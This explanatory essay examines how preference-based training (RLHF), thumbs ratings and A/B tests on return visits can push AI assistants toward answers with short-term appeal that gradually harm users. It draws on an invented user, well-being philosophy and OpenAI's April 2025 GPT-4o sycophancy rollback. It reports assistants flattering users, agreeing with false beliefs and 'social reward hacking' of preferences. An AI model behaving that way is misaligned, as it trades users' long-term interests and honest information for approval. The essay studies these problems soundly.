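# Gradual harm from optimising AI systems for stated user preferences

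## Stated preferences and how AI assistants are trained on them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models (programs that produce text) that developers have trained to answer questions and carry out requests. Part of that training relies on people's judgements about which answers they like. Developers also track how users rate the finished product and how often they return to it. An assistant built this way can give people what they ask for each time and may still leave them worse off after some months. Researchers disagree about how often that happens and whether it is a different problem from a single bad answer.

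Ruth, an invented user, has a partner who has started to work away during the week, and his messages have become short. One evening she pastes a few of them into an assistant and asks whether he is losing interest. The assistant replies that short messages usually come from a tired person, and that nothing she describes suggests he wants to leave. She feels better and presses the thumbs-up button. She asks again every evening after that and rates each answer highly. At first she also talks it over with her sister and a friend at work, but after three months she consults only the assistant.

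Ruth's *stated preference* is what she expresses: her request for reassurance, her thumbs-up and, on evenings when the app shows her two answers side by side, her choice between them. Her *revealed preference* is what an observer infers from her behaviour that she wants. She returns every evening, so she apparently wants more of these conversations, but that inference is less secure than it seems. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training method, mentions page-view time, closing a tab and repeating a question as behaviour that can be used as a proxy for preference, and warns that developers may adopt such measures without considering how they interact with the product itself. Ruth repeats a question every night, perhaps because the answers please her or perhaps because they never settle anything. Neither kind of preference is the same as her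 underlying need, which is what serves her life over time.

A *discrete harmful act* is a single answer or action that someone can identify as harmful by itself. If the assistant had explained how to read the partner's phone in secret, a reviewer could have flagged it from that transcript alone. *Gradual harm* builds up over many interactions, none of which need be harmful on its own. If Ruth has been harmed, the harm was gradual. Each reply was kind and fairly plausible, and a reviewer would probably have passed any of them. She may also be fine, since the relationship may be sound and the sister may have been a poor adviser.

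*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, gives one account of how small effects could add up. Someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that the belief helped to create. Ruth, reassured nightly, never asks her partner about the messages, and by the third month she is living in a relationship where nobody has raised the subject. The researchers argue for this effect but could not measure it, because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites press accounts of people who lost touch with reality over weeks of chatbot use. Their families described growing reliance, withdrawal and lost sleep, and rarely a single catastrophic reply. These are extreme cases and don't show how common the pattern is.

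### From a choice between two answers to a trained assistant

Developers begin with a base model, which is trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model is of little use by itself, as an example from Lambert shows. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush's name, followed by fragments about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, produces a two-sentence answer and stops.

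Developers call those later stages post-training. The part that concerns preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 established its standard form, which both Lambert and another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lay out in three steps:

1. The developers show the base model good examples of questions with answers, so that it learns to answer a question instead of continuing the text.
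2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the *preference model* (many papers call it a reward model), learns to predict their choice.
3. The assistant writes fresh answers and the preference model scores them. A learning algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The people in the second step are mostly paid workers, so their stated preferences are used in place of Ruth's. They often give their preference on a scale, for instance from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Before training, developers commonly simplify this to which option was preferred, so a strong preference counts no more than a slight one.

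The preference model assigns each answer a score, and the gap between two scores gives the probability that a person will choose one over the other. The usual formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) states it, is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to be chosen. If they differ by one point, about 73% of choices should go to the higher-scoring answer, and if they differ by two points, about 88% should.

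Suppose a developer shows a hundred raters one of Ruth's conversations with two possible replies. The first reassures her, and the second suggests that she ask her partner what is going on. If 73 raters pick the reassurance, training will push its score about one point above the other's. Some may have found it kinder, and others more accurate or just shorter, but the score doesn't record their reasons. Lambert notes that a model that scores replies this way reduces many considerations to one number, and that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

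In the third step the developers look for the assistant, written $\pi$, that does best on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the assistant's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Developers include the penalty because the preference model only approximates human judgement, and an assistant optimised too strongly for the score can produce answers that score well without being good. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate preference model and trains the assistant directly on the pairwise comparisons.

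Lambert illustrates the effect of preference training with a person who panics about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one first acknowledges that the situation sounds stressful, then suggests a single practice run and some rest. Preference training is largely what makes a model that can already answer do so in the warmer way, and most people would call that an improvement.

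Both formulas deal with one prompt and one answer. The *time horizon*, the period over which training counts the effects of an answer, ends roughly when the rater makes a choice. In longer conversations, raters normally judge only the last turn. A thoughtful rater might well look ahead and prefer the reply that sends Ruth to talk to her partner, but the training signal then contains the rater's guess about her future rather than information about what happened to her. Anderson and colleagues argue that such labels are popular because they are cheap to collect and easy to optimise, while outcomes weeks later are neither.

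### Thumbs, return visits and product tests

After an assistant's release, its users supply judgements too. Many apps put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and some occasionally show two answers and let the user pick the better one. These choices can be very noisy. For example, Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT answers with almost the same content. Some companies train on such data and others only use it to compare models, so a user like Ruth generally can't know how the company uses her ratings.

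OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company starts from written principles and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to help teach its models to apply them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the third step of training combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025, an update to GPT‑4o added another reward based on the thumbs ratings. The case for adding it was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and praised users more than the facts or their interests warranted.

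Before a launch, OpenAI also runs A/B tests, in which a sample of users gets the new version of a product, the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, which show revealed preference. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Several candidates for that month's update reached A/B testing. Four employees said one stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

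OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do, and that it tracks daily, weekly and monthly returns as a sign that the product is useful. Returns often are a sign of usefulness, but a count of them doesn't distinguish Ruth from someone who opens ChatGPT every morning to fix spreadsheets.

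A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings changes the model at each step of training, while an A/B test only picks among finished candidates. The test therefore has little influence on any one launch, but it lets a company select for return visits without ever using them as a reward. Companies also repeat this selection. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT‑4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes RLHF in commercial systems as a process in which developers keep revising the preference data and the reward models.

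### What had changed by 2026

Developers no longer rely only on human comparisons to train models. They also write long documents that set out how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and make heavy use of *synthetic data*, meaning training examples that models generate.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Lambert describes as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF, shows how developers can use a written document to train a model. A model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against one of the written principles and rewrites it, and the developers train on the rewritten version. Then a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. Its choice replaces a human comparison, and the rest of the pipeline runs as before.

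Cost explains much of the change. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more and a model's comparison at under a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of data at equal budgets by training three small open models on one or the other. It assumed $1.30 for each human comparison and one to two cents for each synthetic one, so a thousand dollars bought 769 human comparisons or tens of thousands of synthetic ones. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where both were tested, though most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars. Results from human data kept improving as the budget grew. On general helpfulness, human data overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models once the budget reached $13,000, but it never caught up on summarising text.

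These models had seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, and another language model judged the results. That judge agreed with two human annotators in 66% to 78% of the comparisons they checked, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

Some developers now buy no new human judgements. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, the RLHF stage takes its prompts from an existing public dataset and its scores from an existing preference model. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is right or whether a piece of code runs. The leading companies devote a growing share of their computing to this kind of training. It is little help with questions like Ruth's, because no program can check whether her partner is losing interest.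 The training signal for such questions still has to come from human judgement or a model's imitation of it.

Sharma and colleagues note that human feedback remains central to post-training. Lambert reports that the leading companies treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although outsiders don't know how they balance it against synthetic data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy but not very biased, while a model's judgements are consistent but have biases that can spread to everything trained on them.

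Unlike a bare comparison, a written specification could in principle instruct the judging model to prefer answers that send Ruth back to her sister. But the judge would still be reading a transcript, so it could penalise only the signs of dependence that appear there.

### Two terms for reading the trials

In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers randomly assign participants to receive a treatment, such as a month of daily chatbot use, or to join a comparison group. The two groups should then start out alike on average, so a later difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the treatment. A survey which finds that heavy users are lonelier can't show that chatbot use made them so, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

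An *effect size* measures how big a difference is. The most common one, *Cohen's d*, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means the average person in the treated group scores higher than about 58% of the comparison group, rather than the 50% expected with no effect.

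## What people need as distinct from what they ask for

If a trial finds that people who talked to a chatbot every day ended the month lonelier than a comparison group, that doesn't by itself show they were worse off, since some of them may have preferred a quieter life. Ruth's case raises the same difficulty. She asked for reassurance, got it and rated it highly. If being well off just means getting what one wants, nothing has gone wrong, even if her sister disagrees. Anyone who suspects that the assistant has harmed her needs a standard of harm other than her preference.

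Someone may want a strong drug only because she doesn't know its long-term effects, so wanting something doesn't always make it good for her. This contradicts the simple view, which Shemmer (2011) states as a definition in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*: something is good for a person if and only if that person desires it. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several replacements for this view, which lead to different conclusions about Ruth.

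### Wanting a different want

The replacement for stated preferences that is closest to the user's own view comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 article on free will, as summarised in Pomona College lecture notes. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. Frankfurt cares most about *second-order volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand his patients, but does not want to take the drug, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

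Frankfurt describes three addicts. The first wishes he did not want the drug but takes it anyway. The second, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered whether he wants the craving to determine what he does. The third is delighted with his addiction.

Ruth could resemble any of them. If she closes the app each night wishing she could stop asking, the assistant is feeding a desire she rejects, and it fails by her own standard. If she has never thought about the habit, we can't use the test to judge the assistant. If she is glad of the habit, the assistant passes the test, even if the habit is harming her.

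Frankfurt was explaining free will and did not set out to give a full account of well-being. Still, second-order desires can be mistaken too. A man brought up to think that needing company is weak may wish he didn't want to ring his friends, even though he would be better off ringing them. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Frankfurt also allows that second-order desires can conflict and that there can be third-order ones. His answer is that a person can identify decisively with one first-order desire, which settles the matter at every level. This establishes which desire she identifies with, but not how she came to identify with it or whether doing so is good for her.

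### Wanting with better information

*Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) starts from a case with no inner conflict. Lonnie, a traveller abroad, feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell from how he feels. Clear fluids would help, but milk would make the dehydration worse.

Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, history and circumstances and no failures of reasoning. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's place, not what he wants for himself, since his situation is so different. Lonnie-Plus would choose the clear fluids. On this account, a person's good is more or less what he would want himself to pursue if he properly understood his own situation.

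The fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because the imagined adviser makes them so. He can therefore be wrong about his own good and suffer for it. Tad, a traveller in the same state who happens to want clear fluids, perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Because such facts vary from person to person, Railton doesn't expect one kind of life to suit everyone.

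Ruth-Plus would know whether the partner is losing interest and how ninety evenings of reassurance have affected Ruth's willingness to ask him. She might tell Ruth to close the app and raise the subject. Or she might know that he is only tired and that the conversations got Ruth through a bad three months. Either answer is consistent with the account, and nobody could tell from a transcript which one is right.

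Shemmer summarises two objections. David Sobel and Connie Rosati argue that full information is impossible, because the adviser would have to know every possible life from the inside, and living from one point of view excludes living from a conflicting one. Rosati adds that a person might reasonably deny that an adviser changed this much is still her. Shemmer also points out that the adviser needs some rule for turning knowledge into advice. The rule could be that she must wish Ruth well, but that would assume the idea of well-being that the account was supposed to explain.

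These objections are serious for a definition of well-being, but much less so for the practice of giving someone a few relevant facts and some time to think. Railton notes that people are fairly confident about the effects of small changes like this. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving for it. *Reflective endorsement*, the approval a person would give after informed and unhurried thought, requires only small changes of this kind.

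### Adaptive preferences

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the model of an *adaptive preference*, a preference that has adjusted to what is available. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster meant an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Other writers use the term more broadly, to describe people who feel better about their lives than their circumstances warrant. In either sense, someone can be satisfied and still be deprived.

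In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues from such cases that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She describes village women who put up with poor conditions until a consciousness-raising programme reached them. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government, but because their discontent had risen sharply, the programme would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

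On one reading of that story, preferences are still the right standard, because the women would have chosen clean water all along if they had known their options. But information may not always be enough. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings without becoming better informed or more rational.

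Adapting one's wants to what one can do is often healthy. Few people would call a runner with a ruined knee deprived if she came to love swimming. She can learn exactly how that preference arose and still stand by it, whereas the fox in Aesop's fable would have to admit that the grapes seem sour because he can't reach them.

Suppose that by the third month Ruth's sister has stopped ringing, and Ruth doesn't mind. Ruth's ratings of the assistant would stay high whether she had outgrown a tiresome adviser or got used to having one person fewer in her life. An assistant may also directly change what she wants, which is a separate problem.

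### Needs that don't depend on wanting

Objective accounts name things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Nussbaum's account lists central human capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason and affiliation with others. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, and a person may decline to use it. Someone who is fasting, unlike someone who is starving, has the capability to be well nourished. On this account, Ruth doesn't have to talk to her sister, but it matters that she still has the opportunity.

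Psychologists have a similar list. Self-determination theory holds that people do well when they satisfy three basic needs, described in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025). *Competence* is the experience of mastering a task or domain, *autonomy* is making choices that are authentically one's own, and *relatedness* is the experience of belonging and social connection. Researchers can test predictions about these needs more easily than predictions about the items on a philosopher's list.

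Ruth's case is mixed under the needs theory. She may feel more connected because something answers her every evening, but she is getting no practice at having a difficult conversation. It is hard to say whether her view of the relationship is still her own.

Neither approach equates well-being with comfort. Anderson and colleagues use the examples of a woman in labour and an athlete in training to show that intense discomfort can be part of something a person values. Their own working definition of well-being is how far an interaction supports someone's functioning and life outcomes over the longer term, and they don't base it on a single philosophical doctrine.

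### Three hard cases

In each of these cases the assistant does what the user asks.

| Standard | A smoker who wants to quit asks for reasons to have one more | A man knowingly prefers solitude and an AI companion | A woman would rather have answers than learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order desires | Harmed | Not harmed if he is glad of the preference | No verdict unless she has a view about it |
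| Informed desires | Almost certainly harmed | Depends on whether the preference survives the facts | Depends on whether she will need the skill |
| Capabilities | Harmed, through her health | Not harmed while other company stays open to him | Harmed if she loses the ability to reason for herself |
| Psychological needs | Harmed, through her autonomy | Relatedness in doubt | Competence in doubt |

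The smoker is the easy case because every standard gives the same result. She has also said that she wants the cigarette and that she wants to quit. A developer who has a reason to look further back than her latest message can notice the wish to quit without a theory of well-being.

Different standards for judging what people need can lead to different conclusions about a solitary man. He might be retired, have had friends and a marriage, and prefer his evenings with a companion app. Under self-determination theory, he should do badly without human contact, but that prediction is about most people, and he may be an exception. The app may also meet some of his needs. Kirk and colleagues allow that AI companions may, in some ways, satisfy the need for relatedness. If he is thriving by his own account and by other measures, it is hard to see what is gained by using the theory to classify him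 as deprived.

The case is different if he settled on solitude after several people had rejected him, and then told himself that people are dull. He would still type the same messages and give the same ratings, so a company that sees only his chat logs can't tell whether this happened, whichever standard it adopts.

Whether the woman who wants answers also needs to learn how to do the task herself depends largely on what she is asking about. If she needs a spreadsheet formula twice a year, she loses nothing she cares about by not learning to write it. But if she is a nursing student who has the AI do every dosage calculation, she will want that skill on the ward, and she would probably say so now if someone asked her.

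Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, list lost opportunities for personal development among the risks of relationships with AI assistants. They worry that developers who never separate short-term from long-term benefit will build nothing suitable for people who want to improve themselves. They don't think everyone should use an assistant for self-improvement, a demand that would be hard to defend even between friends.

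### The case for letting stated preferences decide

Someone could accept all this and still argue that users should have the final say, because they know their own lives and an outsider who overrules them normally has less information. Ruth knows how her partner sounded on the phone and how good her sister's advice usually is, while the assistant has only what she has typed.

Idealised desires are also impossible to observe. Railton concedes that giving someone the information needed to idealise her may change her psychology, and so change the interests one hoped to measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a related result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who show that the same behaviour fits both a person who pursues what she wants and a person who systematically defeats her own wants, and that a preference for simpler explanations doesn't settle which is right. Observers who allow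 that some choices are mistakes therefore can't identify those mistakes from choices alone.

Psychologists also disagree about whether well-being is pleasure or meaning, and philosophers dispute every account above. A company that claims to know what its users need would have to choose among these accounts, and it has a commercial interest in the choice.

The argument from self-knowledge is strong for the present but weaker for slow effects. Lonnie couldn't feel that he was dehydrated, and Ruth can't compare her third month with the one she would have had without the assistant. The argument also supports asking Ruth herself rather than paid raters who know nothing of her life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters usually judge how good an answer is of its kind, for example how well it follows instructions, rather than what would be good for the user as a whole.

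Researchers can gather partial evidence of people's idealised preferences by asking them weeks later what they regret, or by asking a smoker on a calm morning how she would like the assistant to respond at a bad moment. Railton notes that asking people about their preferences can change the preferences they express, so ordinary preferences are hard to observe too. The Armstrong and Mindermann result also undermines inferring what users want from their return visits.

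The disagreement among experts doesn't make stated preference a neutral fallback, because one person's stated preferences can conflict. If the smoker asks for help with quitting on Monday and for an excuse on Thursday, someone has to decide which request counts for more. Training on ratings of single answers rewards the excuse for pleasing her on Thursday, without counting her wish on Monday to quit. Developers who train this way are choosing between what is good for her now and what is good for her later, whether or not they mean to.

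These replies concern whether someone has come to harm. A user's stated preference counts for much more on the separate question of what an assistant may do when she insists, because people are entitled to make some mistakes.

### How researchers apply these ideas to AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach to alignment *preferentist*, meaning that it treats preferences as an adequate stand-in for values and aims to satisfy them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes this as still the dominant technical approach and criticises current methods for treating preferences as uniform and static.

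Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference-based rewards for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework. Homework is an odd example, since a student may need the practice more than the solution. They object to using such rewards for an assistant that helps someone over a long period. If a person's preferences change only because she learns more, the assistant can aim at what she would want if better informed. But if her values themselves change, there may be no better-informed preferences to aim at, and serving whatever she wants now risks changing her wants for the worse.

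Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning assistants with the ideal of a good assistant instead. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, or pretend to know the best option when the choice is hard. It also attends to the values behind a request and respects other people. Ruth asks for reassurance, presumably because she values the relationship. They argue that existing methods could train for this, because raters already apply norms such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and developers could have them apply a better one. The hard part is deciding what that norm should contain, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave to society collectively.

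Kirk and colleagues focus on the relationship between one user and one system. They use the term *socioaffective alignment* to mean aligning an AI system with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. Developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed before the conversation starts, but months of conversation may change both what she wants and how she judges answers, and so change the goals the system is meant to serve. One way this can go wrong is what Kirk and colleagues call *social reward hacking*, in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, at the expense of her long-term well-being. This can happen even if neither the system nor the user intends it.

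Kirk and colleagues pose three dilemmas, each linked to a psychological need. The competence dilemma is whether an assistant should serve a person's present self or challenge it for the sake of the future one. They suggest, for instance, that an assistant might add some friction so that people keep their abilities. The autonomy dilemma is how someone can remain the author of her choices when the system keeps shaping her preferences. The relatedness dilemma is how to weigh good AI companionship against human connection. The paper is conceptual and mostly leaves these questions open. Kirk and colleagues also note that AI's influence on people's preferences has received surprisingly little empirical study.

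Manzini and colleagues require only that a relationship with an AI assistant not be inappropriate, and they test it against benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They presume a relationship is inappropriate if its burdens consistently outweigh its benefits. They separate flourishing from benefit so that short-term gains don't hide whether someone is becoming the person she wants to be. They class both ratings and clicks as revealed preferences, which they consider a remote proxy for what people care about more deeply. They acknowledge that their four values come from Western thinking about relationships between humans, and that an assistant can simulate care without being able to feel it.

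### A standard that is weak enough

All three groups at some point rely on what a user would approve of if she understood her situation. That suggests a fairly weak standard for harm. A pattern of use has harmed someone if she would judge, by her own values, that she would have been better off without it, given time to think and accurate information about what it did to her life and how she came to want it.

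This requires only some relevant facts, not full information, so it avoids the problem of an adviser who has lived every possible life. Those facts include the origin of the preference, which addresses the case of the fox. Objective needs still matter as evidence, since Railton expects physical and psychological well-being to be among the things people most reliably care about on reflection. If a trial finds that an assistant makes people lonelier or less able to work without it, that creates a presumption of harm, which a user can rebut with a considered view of her own case.

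Nussbaum would probably reject this standard because it counts someone as unharmed if her expectations have sunk so low that she remains content even when she knows the facts. It also counts the retired man who chose his solitude as unharmed, which seems right, and it probably counts the nursing student as harmed. For Ruth, the answer depends largely on whether she would have spoken to her partner in the second week if the assistant had not been there.

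## How training on user approval selects for short-term appeal

Nobody who trains an assistant finds out whether Ruth would have spoken to her partner in the second week without it. All the developers get is a thumbs-up on a Tuesday evening. They may want her to do well and may have hired careful raters, and training can still push the assistant towards answers that serve her badly. This takes four steps:

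1. Users or raters judge an answer within the conversation, usually moments after reading it.
2. The answer's later effects, on her relationship or her habits, happen where the developers collect no data.
3. Training makes answers that earned approval more likely. It can't make an answer less likely because of a cost that nobody recorded.
4. If the answers with the most immediate appeal also tend to cost the user something later, training makes those answers more common.

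No step requires anyone to intend harm. The condition in step 4 often fails, though, because for many requests early appeal and later benefit go together. Code that pleases a programmer because it runs tonight, for example, will probably still run next month. The problem arises only when early appeal and later benefit differ.

Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, the reinforcement learning term for the difficulty of working out which earlier actions contributed to a later result. Ruth gets about ninety answers in three months, and many other things happen to her in that time. Even a developer who learned that the relationship had ended couldn't tell which answer contributed, if any did.

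### An example with numbers

Of the hundred raters described earlier, 73 preferred the reply that reassured Ruth to the one that suggested asking her partner, which put reassurance about one point ahead. Suppose each reassuring reply also makes Ruth a little more likely to put off the conversation, and that this does 0.05 points of harm a day for the next thirty days, which the raters can't see. The suggestion has no later effect.

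Suppose also that the model gives each reply half the time before training. The training objective, a score minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, has an exact solution in this case. Training multiplies the odds of reassurance by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is its lead in points and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.5$, the result depends on how many later days the score takes into account:

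| Later days counted | Lead of reassurance | Share of replies that reassure after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 88% |
| 10 | +0.5 | 73% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 30 | −0.5 | 27% |

The ranking reverses at twenty days. Under ordinary preference training (top row), the assistant reassures more often than the raters would have chosen. With a weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.25$, the share in that row rises to 98%.

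I chose the daily loss so that the ranking would reverse. At 0.02 points a day, reassurance would still score higher after thirty days, and the raters would have been right. It is also much harder to score a bad month on the same scale as a rater's choice in practice than in an invented example.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general result. Take any behaviour $g$ that an answer either shows or doesn't. In the notation used here, training changes its frequency by

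$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

with both quantities calculated over the original model's answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it goes along with high values of $e^{r/\beta}$. Optimisation therefore amplifies a tendency that the original model already has. If the model almost never shows the behaviour, there is little to amplify. When the penalty is weak, a few answers with extremely high scores can also outweigh a small difference in the averages.

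Shapira and colleagues tested this on agreement with false beliefs. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, had a model write 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available preference models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then generated several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they chose from more replies, the selected reply was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest, so the preference models favoured correction on most questions. However, these questions had known answers, which a preference model can partly learn to recognise, and Ruth's question has no known answer.

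### When people use something more and value it less

Users' behaviour, like their ratings, can mislead a developer about what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare an online platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly emptied, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away.

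In the model, a user looks at a series of items, such as posts or videos. She has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what she actually wants. After each item there is a probability $p$ that the impulsive self carries her on to the next without a decision. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Each item is worth $\bar v$ to the reflective self on average until it has had enough, and after each item it remains interested with probability $q$. Every item also costs her $W$, the value of whatever else she could be doing. The expected number of items she looks at, $T$, and her expected net benefit, $S$, are

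$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If the second expression would be negative, she stays away, and her engagement and benefit are both zero. The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the number of items she looks at after her reflective self has finished. These items add to her engagement, but each one reduces her benefit by $W$.

Take $W = 1$, $\bar v = 2$ and $q = 0.8$, and let the platform make its content more compulsive without making it any better:

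| Chance that impulse carries her on ($p$) | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (she quits) | 0 |

The user's visits double in length while their value to her falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only $p$ varies, the level that maximises engagement always leaves the user with zero benefit, so the result doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. The platform sees steady growth until she suddenly stops coming. This can happen even though the platform in the model wants only to make its users happy, because it takes long visits as evidence that it has.

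Engagement can also be a good guide to user benefit. If the platform raises $q$ and $\bar v$ while $p$ stays at zero, longer visits mean happier users. If more compulsive items are also more enjoyable, engagement and benefit can rise together up to a point and then diverge. Visit length alone isn't enough to tell which is happening.

In the model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so a user who comes back must expect some benefit. This lends some support to OpenAI's view that return visits are more informative than time spent. But it assumes that people can estimate what the app does for them and that they don't open it out of habit. Both assumptions may be false for Ruth. The model also leaves out any effect of past use on what people want later, so it can't represent an assistant that gains approval by changing its users' preferences.

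Meta has openly optimised chat products for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained preference models on the rankings. It then compared new versions with old ones in seven-day A/B tests. Seven of the eight versions tested after launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

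Nie and colleagues judged progress by engagement, safety and how well a character followed its instructions. The share of replies that broke those instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so people may have talked longer partly because the product had improved. We can't distinguish this explanation from a higher $p$ with a week of usage data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two accounts of the update that made GPT‑4o sycophantic, a short one on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

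The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and better use of memory and fresher data. In its longer account, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

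The resulting model did more than flatter people. It validated their doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Safety evaluations concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. No evaluation used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

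OpenAI therefore had to choose between its testers' doubts and its users' approval. It chose to follow the users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

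In the shorter account, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it uses feedback. In the longer account, it also promises to test for sycophancy before launch, offer some users an optional early trial, and let behavioural problems block a release even when the A/B results are good.

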